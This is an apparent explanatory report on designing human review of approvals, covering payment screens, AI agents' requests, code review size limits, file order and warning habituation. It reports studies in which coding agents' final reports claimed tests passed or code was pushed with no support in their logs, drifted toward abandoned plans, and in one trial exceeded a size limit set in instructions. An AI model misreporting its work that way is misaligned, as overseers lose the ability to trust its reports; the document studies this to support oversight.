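People in the experiment could rely on the summary sentence above the buttons because the researchers assumed that every such sentence was correct. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that would have to write these sentences in practice. Of 120 actions that broke the rules, it detected 107, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six, and missed seven. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have had some warning about the six but none about the seven.

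Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web. In one study, 12 people tried three kinds of summary and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary built around citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. The tasks were not evenly matched, so these figures are only a rough guide.

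People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up the price, but not that it read the price for the wrong day.

The researchers then built the checklist into a fuller display and compared it with the agent's ordinary one. Another 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Accuracy across all the answers rose only from 73% to 77%. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the rise came entirely from fewer rejections of correct answers.

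When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old display. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement raised people's confidence. These marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so they also appeared beside requirements that the agent had wrongly counted as met.

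This matters for a review step because a reviewer who is unsure about an account number may phone the supplier, while one who feels sure will approve the payment. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide among 36 people who oversaw AI agents. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in a way that would have exposed the hidden defect.

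A summary is safer if it gives the reviewer something to check. A reviewer who reads "Account number verified" can only decide whether to trust the system, but one who reads "Same account as the last 14 payments, confirmed by phone on 3 March" knows what was checked and can look up the call. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives people deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they would use links to the evidence.

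### Putting the conclusion first

Doctors' notes traditionally follow the SOAP format, which lists what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan, in that order. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* credits the format to Larry Weed and explains that the order matches how the writer works, starting with raw data, then working out what is wrong with the patient and then deciding what to do. A newer format, APSO, moves the assessment and plan to the top.

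The order that helps a writer think may not suit a reader. In an eye-tracking study by Brown and colleagues, hospital doctors spent most of their time on the plan, and physicians in another study turned to it first. APSO puts the assessment and plan at the top, so these readers don't have to scroll past the rest of the note. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an opinion article about neurology notes, reports that APSO has become more popular. It recommends that each organisation choose one of the two formats and that doctors use collapsible sections.

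The case for APSO is therefore based mainly on doctors' reading habits and preferences. These give good reason to expect that it saves time, but they do not show that doctors miss fewer problems when the assessment comes first. A doctor who trusts the assessment at the top may be less likely to read as far as an abnormal blood result at the bottom.

That risk is greater at a review step, where the reader's job is to catch the system's mistakes. If the screen begins with "Recommendation: approve", the reviewer may read the rest looking for reasons to agree. It is probably better to put the proposed action and its effect first and the system's recommendation lower down. This advice is based on reasoning, not a trial, though the organised version in Hossain and colleagues' experiment followed a similar approach.

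### When the AI system writes the request

An AI agent often writes its own request for approval, which can cause problems even if the agent is honest.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents reported with what they had done in thousands of real programming sessions. The software that runs an agent, not the agent itself, logs every file the agent reads or edits and every command it runs. A typical session had 59 logged actions, while the agent's final report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

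Any short report has to leave out most actions, so this figure is not alarming in itself. But reviewers cannot treat an unusually thin report as a warning sign, because reports on agent code that developers later had to change or remove left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did.

False claims are a more serious problem than omissions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained no test run. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no command that would do this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no support in the log for 63 of them. They picked the claims to cover a range of verdicts from an automated checker, so this does not mean that agents' claims are wrong 64% of the time.

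The automated checker, a language model, accepted 66 of the 99 claims, while 36 passed the check by hand. A company that uses a second model to compare each report with the log may therefore get too favourable an answer. Simple rules are more reliable where they apply. For example, software can search the log for a test run whenever an agent claims that the tests passed.

The reports also drifted towards the agents' original plans. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the steps in its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. This is unhelpful for reviewers, who most need to know about departures. The comparison is coarse because it sorts actions into only six broad types. In addition, 83% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code, and the data don't show why the drift occurs.

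People sometimes miss such mistakes even when the evidence is one click away. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, an agent reported that it had added three items to an online food order. The participant believed the report, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

A request for approval should therefore state at least three things, and the agent should not be the only source for any of them:

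- **The exact action.** The software should copy this from the command that will run, such as the payment instruction that goes to the bank. If the amount or the account changes after approval, the software should ask again.
- **What nobody can undo.** The company can decide this in advance by listing actions such as sending money, emailing a customer or deleting a file that has no backup.
- **What departs from the instruction.** The request should quote the user's own words next to the difference. Software can detect some departures, such as a new account number. The agent has to report others, such as choosing a different supplier because the first had run out of stock.

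The agent's explanation can come after these, labeled as the agent's own. It should mention anything the agent did not check.

An agent asking a reviewer to approve a payment might write, "Invoice processed and ready for payment. Everything looks correct." A better request would be: "Pay €5,000 to Larsen Ltd, account ending 0926. Your instruction was to pay the account on file, which ends 4471. The new number comes from an email, and nobody has confirmed it. We may not get the money back once it is sent." The second request is longer, but a reviewer can act on it without opening anything else.

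AI companies have begun to ask for similar behaviour from their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude works so fast that it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to limit the side effects of their actions and to tell users about them. These documents describe intended behaviour, so a reviewer still needs the log to find out what a model did.

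### Redesigning the payment screen

The payments company can use these findings to rebuild its 40-field screen. The first step is to sort the fields by what a reviewer needs them for. The numbers here are invented, and another company's would differ.

| What happens to the fields | Number | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay in view | 4 | Supplier's name, amount, currency, account number | They define the payment, and a mistake in them is expensive |
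| They appear only when a check fails | 15 | Purchase order amount, tax code, due date | Software can compare them with other records by fixed rules |
| They move to a panel | 13 | Invoice number, supplier's address, contact person | Reviewers use them to look into a problem, not to find one |
| They leave the screen | 8 | Batch number, document format, template version | They would not reveal an error that a reviewer could act on |

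The company could then take the following steps.

1. Write down the decisions that the reviewer has to make. Here there are two: whether the company owes the money, and whether the money is going to the right account. A field that helps with neither should not be in view. It also helps to know which fields change. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, measured how similar each hospital note was to the previous one for the same patient, and the company can compare a supplier's payments in the same way. A field that rarely changes should stay in view only if a change would be serious, as it would be for the account number.

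2. Put the payment itself at the top, in one line: "Pay €5,000 to Larsen Ltd." The software should take this line from the instruction that will go to the bank. If it came from the invoice or from the agent's summary, the reviewer might approve one payment while the bank received another.

3. Show the confirmed account number directly below the proposed one. The old screen gave reviewers nothing to compare it with. If the two numbers match, one short line is enough. If they differ, the screen should show both in full and highlight the change.

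4. Add the date when someone last confirmed the account, and how they did it. A fraudster who has also altered the supplier's record can make the two numbers match. A recent date, or a confirmation by email only, may then be the reviewer's only clue.

5. Let software check the 15 fields that have fixed rules, and report only the problems, such as "€400 above the purchase order". The screen should not have a row of green check marks for the rest, because similar marks may have given people false confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. But an empty space could mean either that a check passed or that it never ran. The screen should therefore also report missing checks, for example "No purchase order found".

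6. Put the 13 reference fields in one panel that is normally closed. If a check fails, the panel should open at the relevant field, because reviewers may not bother to look for it. No field belongs in the panel if it is the only sign of an expensive error.

7. Take the other eight fields off the screen and keep them in the company's records, where auditors can still find them.

8. Place the system's recommendation below the facts, with links to the invoice and the record of the confirmation call. Reviewers can then form a view of the payment before they read the system's.

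9. Add a third button, "Hold and ask", beside "Approve" and "Reject". A reviewer with a small doubt may not want to reject a payment that is probably fine, and would otherwise approve it.

The reviewer now always sees six fields, four from the old screen and two new ones. By the earlier estimate, six is the most a reviewer can read in nine seconds, so someone who works at the old speed can read them all. Matching numbers take little time because the software has already compared them.

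The time saved can go to the unusual cases. Suppose that 110 of the day's 120 payments are routine and take nine seconds each, while the other ten have a changed account or a failed check and take five minutes each. The total is about 67 minutes. Reading all 40 fields of every request would take two hours, not including any phone calls.

If one of the software's rules is wrong, every reviewer using the new screen will miss the same error every time, whereas someone scanning the old screen's 40 fields might occasionally have noticed an odd tax code. The company should therefore record each error found after approval, along with where its field was on the screen. If several involve the due date, the company can correct the rule or move the due date back into view.

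## Limiting the size of one review

The payments company could shorten its screen because most of the 40 fields did not help anyone decide. A code review can leave out less, since any changed line may contain a fault, so many software teams limit how much a person reviews at once. Software is also a good place to study these limits, because review tools record how many lines and files each request contains.

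### What a code reviewer sees

The author of a pull request uploads a set of changes with a title and a description. On GitHub and most similar platforms, the reviewer sees the changed files one below another in alphabetical order. Colours mark the added and removed lines. The reviewer can comment on any line, and the author replies or uploads a new version. This continues until the reviewer approves the change and someone merges it, or the author gives up.

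Changed lines and files are easy to count, but they only roughly measure how much work a review involves. Besides reading the changes, the reviewer may have to compare a line with its documentation, or with code in another file that depends on it. A subtle change to one line can take longer to check than a rename that appears in 300 places.

### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Common advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study of the team behind MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software. An article on CM Crossroads describes the study, which ended in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software, which made the review tool that Cisco used, analysed the data.

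Reviewers logged defects in the tool in much the same way as comments, and the tool also recorded the lines reviewed and the hours spent. Smart Bear then calculated:

defect density = defects logged ÷ lines reviewed × 1,000

Defect density fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after an hour.

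The study's main weakness is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may have missed more defects in large changes, or large changes may have had fewer defects per line, for example because they included code that someone had only moved. If one reviewer finds 10 defects in 200 lines and another finds 25 in 1,000 lines, the densities are 50 and 25 defects per 1,000 lines, but these figures don't show which reviewer missed more.

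Smart Bear interpreted low defect density in two ways. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews turned up hardly any defects. After examining 300 of them, Smart Bear concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, leaving fewer for reviewers to find. For large reviews, it took low density as a sign that reviewers were doing a worse job. Both interpretations may be right, but density alone cannot distinguish them.

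The advice on speed has a similar problem. Defect density and review speed are both calculated from the number of lines, so a change that renames one variable in hundreds of places will appear to have few defects and a fast review, however careful the reviewer is. The one-hour limit follows from the other two, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

The reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that average. The article does not explain the statistical methods and refers readers to a book for them. Smart Bear had a commercial reason to show that reviewing code with its tool works, but it is less clear that it had a reason to prefer one line limit over another.

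### What independent studies have found about size

Some independent evidence supports small reviews. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) cites work by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who found that people reviewed small changes significantly better than longer, more complex ones. Baum and colleagues also linked working memory, which keeps information in mind during a task, to finding defects that span several places in the code. This is a plausible reason size matters, because a reviewer who reaches the twelfth file may have forgotten a detail in the second.

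In the largest recent study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. They assumed that reviewers had missed a fault in a file if the next change to that file fixed a bug. They identified fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "fail" in developers' descriptions of their changes.

By this measure, reviewers missed a fault in more than 60% of files from pull requests with two or three files, about 35% from those with ten, and more than 59% from those with about 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small requests may leave out context that reviewers need, while very large ones divide their attention.

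That explanation is possible, but the study did not test it. Small pull requests may often be hurried repairs to troublesome code, which would soon need another repair no matter how well someone reviewed the first. The measure also counts 57% of all the files as containing a missed fault, and some of the later fixes it relies on probably dealt with older bugs. Overall, size was only weakly related to later fixes, and Rahman and colleagues warn teams not to treat ten files as ideal.

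The figures on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, the odds that a file receives a comment are about a quarter as high in a 20-file request as in a five-file request. This pattern is what one would expect if reviewers gave each extra file less attention, although some files need no comment and reviewers may read a file without leaving one.

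So there is reasonable support for keeping reviews small, but independent research has not confirmed a limit of 200 or 400 lines.

### Files near the end of the list

Even with a size limit, a reviewer may not read every file with equal care. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined whether a file's position in the list affects its review. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. They focused on requests with at most ten files and counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that a long argument about one line would not distort the results.

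Files near the top received more comments. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203 over the whole review and −0.152 for the first version the author uploaded, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the number of lines added and removed, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test.

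In a separate analysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* estimated that each file received about 16% fewer comments than the one before it. At that rate, the fifth file would receive half as many as the first.

These figures do not show that position caused the difference. Alphabetical order groups certain kinds of file together, and the files near the top may need more discussion. A reviewer may also comment on a mistake once and expect the author to correct it in later files, although Fregnan and colleagues found such comments in only eight of the 100 pull requests they checked by hand.

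They therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five Java files. Unknown to the participants, two of the files contained a defect. For 56 people, one of the defective files came first and the other last. For the other 50, the researchers swapped the two by renaming them. The defective files were 46 and 44 lines long, and neither depended on the other.

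One defect was a corner case, an error at the edge of a range. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one option in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then ran the next option, which doubled that cost.

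| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

When the file with the corner case came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, which is a 64% drop in the odds. For the other defect, the missing break, the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.35). People often misread the 64% figure. Rahman and colleagues, for example, write that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected.

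Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Yet 77 of the 106 did not think a file's position had affected their ability to find the corner case. The five files together had fewer than 300 lines, so this happened well within the 400-line limit.

### Why the two defects differed

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case takes more mental effort to find. The code looks normal on its own, so a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. One participant who missed the defect admitted to not reading the documentation carefully enough. A missing break, by contrast, is a familiar pattern that a programmer can spot without understanding what the program is for. One participant who found it said they always look for break statements because they have forgotten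 them in their own code.

If this is right, tired or hurried reviewers will still catch faults that look wrong but miss those they can find only by comparison, such as a wrong bank account number.

However, the effect of file position may not differ between the two defects. Putting the file first increased the share of people who found the missing break by nine percentage points, compared with 25 for the corner case. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a difference of 16 points between these effects, give or take 28. The experiment had enough participants to detect a large effect of position, but not enough to show that the effect depends on the type of defect. Fregnan and colleagues did not test their explanation and leave that to future studies.

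### Criticism and a replication at JetBrains

Shape of Code praised the experiment's design but called the analysis of its results confused. In its own model, which combined the two defects, a defect's position affected whether people found it, but there was no significant difference between the two defects. The model explained almost none of the variation between participants.

Position could have a real effect despite this criticism. Even for the corner case alone, position explains only about 6% of the variation in who found it. Whether a person finds a particular defect also depends on many other things, such as skill, concentration and luck. But a team cares about the average over hundreds of reviews, and a drop from 61% to 36% would be large. The criticism does mean that moving a file to the top will not make a careless review careful. Shape of Code estimates that appearing first had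 about the same effect as three years of Java experience.

A more serious limitation is that this is one experiment with one code change. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, only 106 provided usable results, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, repeated the analysis of comments at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. From 51,566 reviews of its IntelliJ IDEA software, they kept the 9,475 that suited the analysis. These averaged almost 15 changed files, fewer than two of which received a comment. The correlation between a file's position and comments was −0.121, weaker than on GitHub but in the same direction.

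Bagirov and colleagues also found that sorting files by the amount of changed code would have moved the files that received comments slightly closer to the top. This result probably underestimates the benefit, because reviewers had seen the files in alphabetical order and commented more on the early ones. The study did not measure whether reviewers found defects, so only the result about comments has been replicated.

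The study by Rahman and colleagues adds little on this point. The share of files that later needed a fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th. But only very large pull requests have a 30th file, so the difference may be due to the size of the pull request as much as the file's position.

### Splitting a mixed change

Developers often put unrelated changes into one pull request, such as a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code. Reviewers then have to work out which lines belong to which purpose. An obvious remedy is to ask developers to submit the changes separately.

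Di Biase and colleagues tested this with 28 professional developers and students, who reviewed changes to a small arcade game. The changes added new behaviour for one of the player's enemies and reorganised code that all the enemies shared. They covered about 100 lines in seven files and included three defects planted by the researchers. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for the new behaviour and one for the reorganised code.

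| | One mixed request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |
| Average time to find a second defect | 4 min 23 s | 6 min 28 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Splitting seems to have helped reviewers recognise sound code, which would raise the legitimate approval rate, but there is no sign that it helped them find more faults. The false-alarm result also depends on only seven comments in total, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the higher risk of a significant result by chance.

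People with two requests took longer to find a second defect once they had found the first. Di Biase and colleagues think the delay came from having to close one request and learn their way around another. The difference may be due to chance, since only six people in each group found a second defect.

The change was also small. A result from splitting 100 lines into two parts is weak evidence about splitting 2,000 lines into ten, where a team would expect the largest benefit. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, had more encouraging results. The student participants completed review tasks better when the changes were separated, and in about the same time.

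### Reading the tests first

Another remedy is to change the order in which reviewers read the code, without limiting its size. Most pull requests contain production code, which is the program itself, and many also contain tests, which check that code automatically. Tests show what the author expects the program to do, so reading them first might help a reviewer notice where the production code does something else.

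In an experiment reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini and colleagues, 2019), 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews. Those who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and about the same share of defects in the production code. But they raised fewer maintainability issues in the production code, such as working code that will be hard to change.

So reading tests first seems to have moved reviewers' attention without increasing it. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues fits this pattern, since reviewers were more likely to find whichever defect came first and less likely to find the one that came last. A team that changes the order of files should therefore decide which files people can read less carefully with the least harm. If a missed fault in the payment code would do more harm than one in its tests, the payment code should come first.

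### AI-written code

Programmers can now use AI to produce more code than their colleagues can read. At Meta, the number and size of code changes grew, and reviewers could not keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) cite another case, a mid-sized company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. The review load rose with output, and AI reviewers largely replaced human ones.

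Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. In the survey, 47% said that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Among those who were already working before AI-assisted programming, 60% said this had become more common and 13% said less common. Similarly, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said less common.

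These are people's impressions, and about nine in ten of those invited did not respond, so the percentages may not represent the whole company. Developers annoyed by large reviews may also have been more likely to answer. But the complaint is consistent with the growth Meta measured.

Developers who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up. If anything, they reported slightly more difficulty, probably because people with heavy workloads are more likely to seek help.

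*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. A person took part in reviewing only 16%, and other AI agents alone reviewed the remaining 23%.

In projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and people, 29% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of those written by people. A person took part in reviewing 30% and 31%, respectively. The 61% figure therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how reviewers treat the agents' work. A maintainer may also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, which would count as no review.

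Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as asking it to fix something, compared with under 2% on requests written by people. They did not account for the size of the requests, so their study cannot show whether larger ones got less review.

### A trial of very small changes

A team can also tell an agent to keep its changes small. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month trial at Bloomberg, the financial data company. The agent looked for minor problems in a team's code, such as unused sections and missing tests, and proposed one correction at a time. Its instructions set a target of roughly ten lines per pull request.

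The team merged 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests, 25 of them without comment. Half of the requests closed within about two and a quarter hours. Four of the seven rejected requests were duplicates of changes the team had already received, so reviewers objected to very little of the work itself.

This is a good sign for small requests, but it does not show that people reviewed them well. Most of the changes applied standard style rules, and the team chose when to run the agent. Fast approval with no comments could mean that the changes were easy to check or that nobody checked them closely, and Williams and colleagues did not plant faults to find out which.

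The changes were also larger than planned. The median was 37 lines and the largest was 168, because the agent sometimes ignored its target when it made the same correction in many places. Nine requests had over 100 lines, and the team still merged more than half of them on the same business day. It later raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything larger. An agent may exceed a limit that appears only in its instructions, so software has to enforce it.

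Reviewers may accept only a few requests a week, even when each one is small. Williams and colleagues asked 12 other Bloomberg engineers how many of these pull requests they would be willing to review. Ten liked the small size of the changes, but eight said they would review two or three a week, and only two would accept more.

### Does splitting only create more requests?

Splitting a large change doesn't reduce the number of lines that someone has to read, and each part takes extra time to open, understand and return to after the author's corrections. The total is:

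review time = lines ÷ reading speed + requests × extra time per request

The table applies this to a 1,200-line change, with a reading speed of 400 lines an hour and five extra minutes per request. The five minutes are a guess, so a team should measure its own figure.

| Lines per request | Requests | Reading | Extra time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 3 h | 5 min | 3 h 5 min |
| 400 | 3 | 3 h | 15 min | 3 h 15 min |
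| 200 | 6 | 3 h | 30 min | 3 h 30 min |
| 40 | 30 | 3 h | 2 h 30 min | 5 h 30 min |
| 10 | 120 | 3 h | 10 h | 13 h |

Splitting one request into six adds 25 minutes, but the reviewer can do each part in half an hour and take breaks in between. That is probably worthwhile, because few people can read code carefully for three hours. Going from six requests to 120 adds more than nine hours, and reviewers may give each request less scrutiny as the approvals add up.

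The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who receives the whole change would spend three hours on it, but they might skim it in 20 minutes. Splitting the change would then increase the time people spend on review. That extra time may be the main benefit of splitting, but managers who expect faster reviews will be disappointed.

Splitting a change into very small parts can also hide faults. For example, one request might change a function to return an amount in cents, while another adds code that treats the amount as euros. Each looks correct by itself, and a reviewer who sees only one of them, or sees them on different days, may miss the mismatch. Rahman and colleagues suggest that small requests can lack context, and this is the most convincing form of that argument.

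Splitting a change is more useful when the parts can be treated differently. A mechanical part, such as renaming a variable, may need only an automatic check, and a change to the database can go to the person who knows the database best. An unnecessary part can be dropped without holding up the rest. An author who cuts a change every 200 lines and sends all the pieces to the same colleague gets none of these benefits.

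The way managers measure work can give developers a reason to split changes even when splitting makes them harder to review. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week.

### Setting a limit

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of developers had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests over a certain size or complexity, and 11% put it among their two most helpful measures. More developers chose asking authors to review their own work first (27%) and explaining the purpose of a change (26%), but more had also tried these measures. A size limit is worth having, but probably in combination with other measures.

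A team could set one as follows.

1. Decide what to count. Leave out files that software generates and changes that a tool can fully verify, such as moved code. Count files as well as lines, because switching between files takes effort.

2. Measure how fast people can read carefully. Give a few reviewers some old changes with faults that the team already knows about, and note the speed at which they still find most of them. Until then, 300 lines an hour is a cautious starting point, since it is below the maximum that Smart Bear recommended.

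3. Choose how long one sitting should last, and multiply:

   limit = careful reading speed × length of a sitting = 300 lines an hour × 0.75 hours = 225 lines

4. Check that reviewers have enough time. If each receives 1,500 lines a day, reading takes five hours, and at least seven requests add about 35 minutes. A reviewer with two hours a day for this work cannot do it at any size limit. The team must then produce less code, assign more reviewers or let low-risk changes through without one.

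5. Ask authors to split larger changes by purpose. Each part should work and make sense by itself, and link to a short description of the whole. If a change can't be split this way, allow an exception, and have the author and reviewer agree on a reading order and at least one break.

6. Have software enforce the limit, especially for AI agents.

7. Put the files where a missed fault would cost the most at the top, whatever the size of the request.

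The same method works for other batches. A payments company that approves changes to supplier records in bulk could time a proper check of one record. If the check takes two minutes and a sitting lasts 40 minutes, the limit is 20 records.

After a month or two, the team should look for signs that it chose the wrong number.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Requests near the limit take no longer to review than ones half their size | Too high: reviewers skim the larger ones |
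| Faults that surface later are mostly in files near the end of the list | Too high, or the order is wrong |
| Reviewers keep opening related requests to understand the one in front of them | Too low, or authors split in the wrong places |
| Faults that surface later involve two requests that each looked correct | Too low, or authors split in the wrong places |
| Many requests fall just under the limit and do nothing useful alone | Authors are cutting by length instead of purpose |
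| Most large changes get an exception | Too low for the team's work, or nobody takes it seriously |
| Requests wait longer each week, whatever their size | Too much work for the reviewers, which no size limit will solve |

A rise in comments is not a reliable sign that the limit works. Rahman and colleagues found that files later needing a fix had been slightly more likely to receive a comment during review, perhaps because reviewers could tell that the code was difficult but did not find the fault.

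## Keeping scrutiny up over hundreds of approvals

A payments reviewer who handles 120 requests a day makes about 26,000 decisions in a working year, and splitting large requests into smaller ones raises that number. Even when each request is short and well laid out, scrutiny can weaken because the requests look alike and because nearly all of them are sound. Researchers have studied the effect of sameness mostly with security warnings, and the effect of rare problems with searches for hidden objects.

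### Habituation to security warnings

People soon stop reading a message they have seen before. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that fall is sensible, because nobody needs to reread a text they already know, but people may then miss a change in the text. In a 2013 experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed.

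Several studies have looked for habituation to warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes one that found a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. In an earlier study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar drop for pictures of ordinary software, though it was steeper for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness. That is a reason not to blame reviewers, but reduced activity in visual areas does not show that someone would approve a dangerous request.

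Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer and also measured what they did. In the first of two experiments, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five days while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They saw 260 images a day for three seconds each:

- 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each
- 20 warnings that looked different each time, also four times each
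- 20 ordinary software screens, four times each
- 20 new software screens, once each

The new screens helped distinguish habituation from tiredness, since a tired person would pay less attention to them too. Participants rated the severity of each warning, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

The average number of fixations per image fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Each repeat of a warning on the same day reduced the number by about a quarter of a fixation, so the second, third and fourth showings together reduced it by about 0.76. Attention partly recovered overnight, with people regaining 0.37 fixations, roughly half of that loss.

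The changing warnings added a symbol, turned the background red, jiggled or zoomed in. Within a day, each further showing reduced eye fixations by 0.31 for a fixed warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Over the whole week, the reductions were 0.115 and 0.091 per showing. Changing the appearance therefore slowed habituation by about a third within a day and a fifth over the week, but did not stop it. People's attention also recovered no more overnight with the changing warnings than with the fixed ones.

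Vance and colleagues also report that overnight recovery shrank as the week went on, but the evidence is weak. The brain data did not show this decline, and the eye-tracking statistic (a chi-squared value of 2.64) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, although they report it as below 0.05.

The second experiment is more relevant to approvals because it measured decisions. For three weeks, people installed apps on their mobile devices and received warnings about the permissions the apps requested, fewer than five a day on average. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, so habituation does not require hundreds of prompts a day. The decline was much slower among people whose warnings changed appearance, and their adherence was still high at the end.

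Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field, in which people who had grown used to routine notifications also responded less to security warnings. Giving the warnings a different look or a different way to respond reduced the effect. In the payments example, a request to pay a changed account should therefore not appear in the same window, with the same button, as the day's 110 routine payments.

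### Why people miss rare faults

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment, loosely modelled on luggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. The researchers varied how often a tool was present. The first two columns below give their results, and the others apply the same rates to 1,000 images.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Targets in 1,000 images | Expected misses |
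|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

People searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When only one image in 100 contained a target, people missed about four times as large a share as when targets were common. If reviewers behave the same way, a company that improves its payment software will see its reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining faults. They would still miss fewer faults in total, but the company can't assume that reviewers who caught 93% of faults in a trial full of errors will do so in ordinary work.

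Later experiments suggest several causes, including a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for rare targets could tell targets from clutter as well as before but had become more reluctant to say "present". They therefore missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms.

Up to a point, this shift is rational. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should reject a request when:

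likelihood ratio > (sound requests ÷ faulty requests) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

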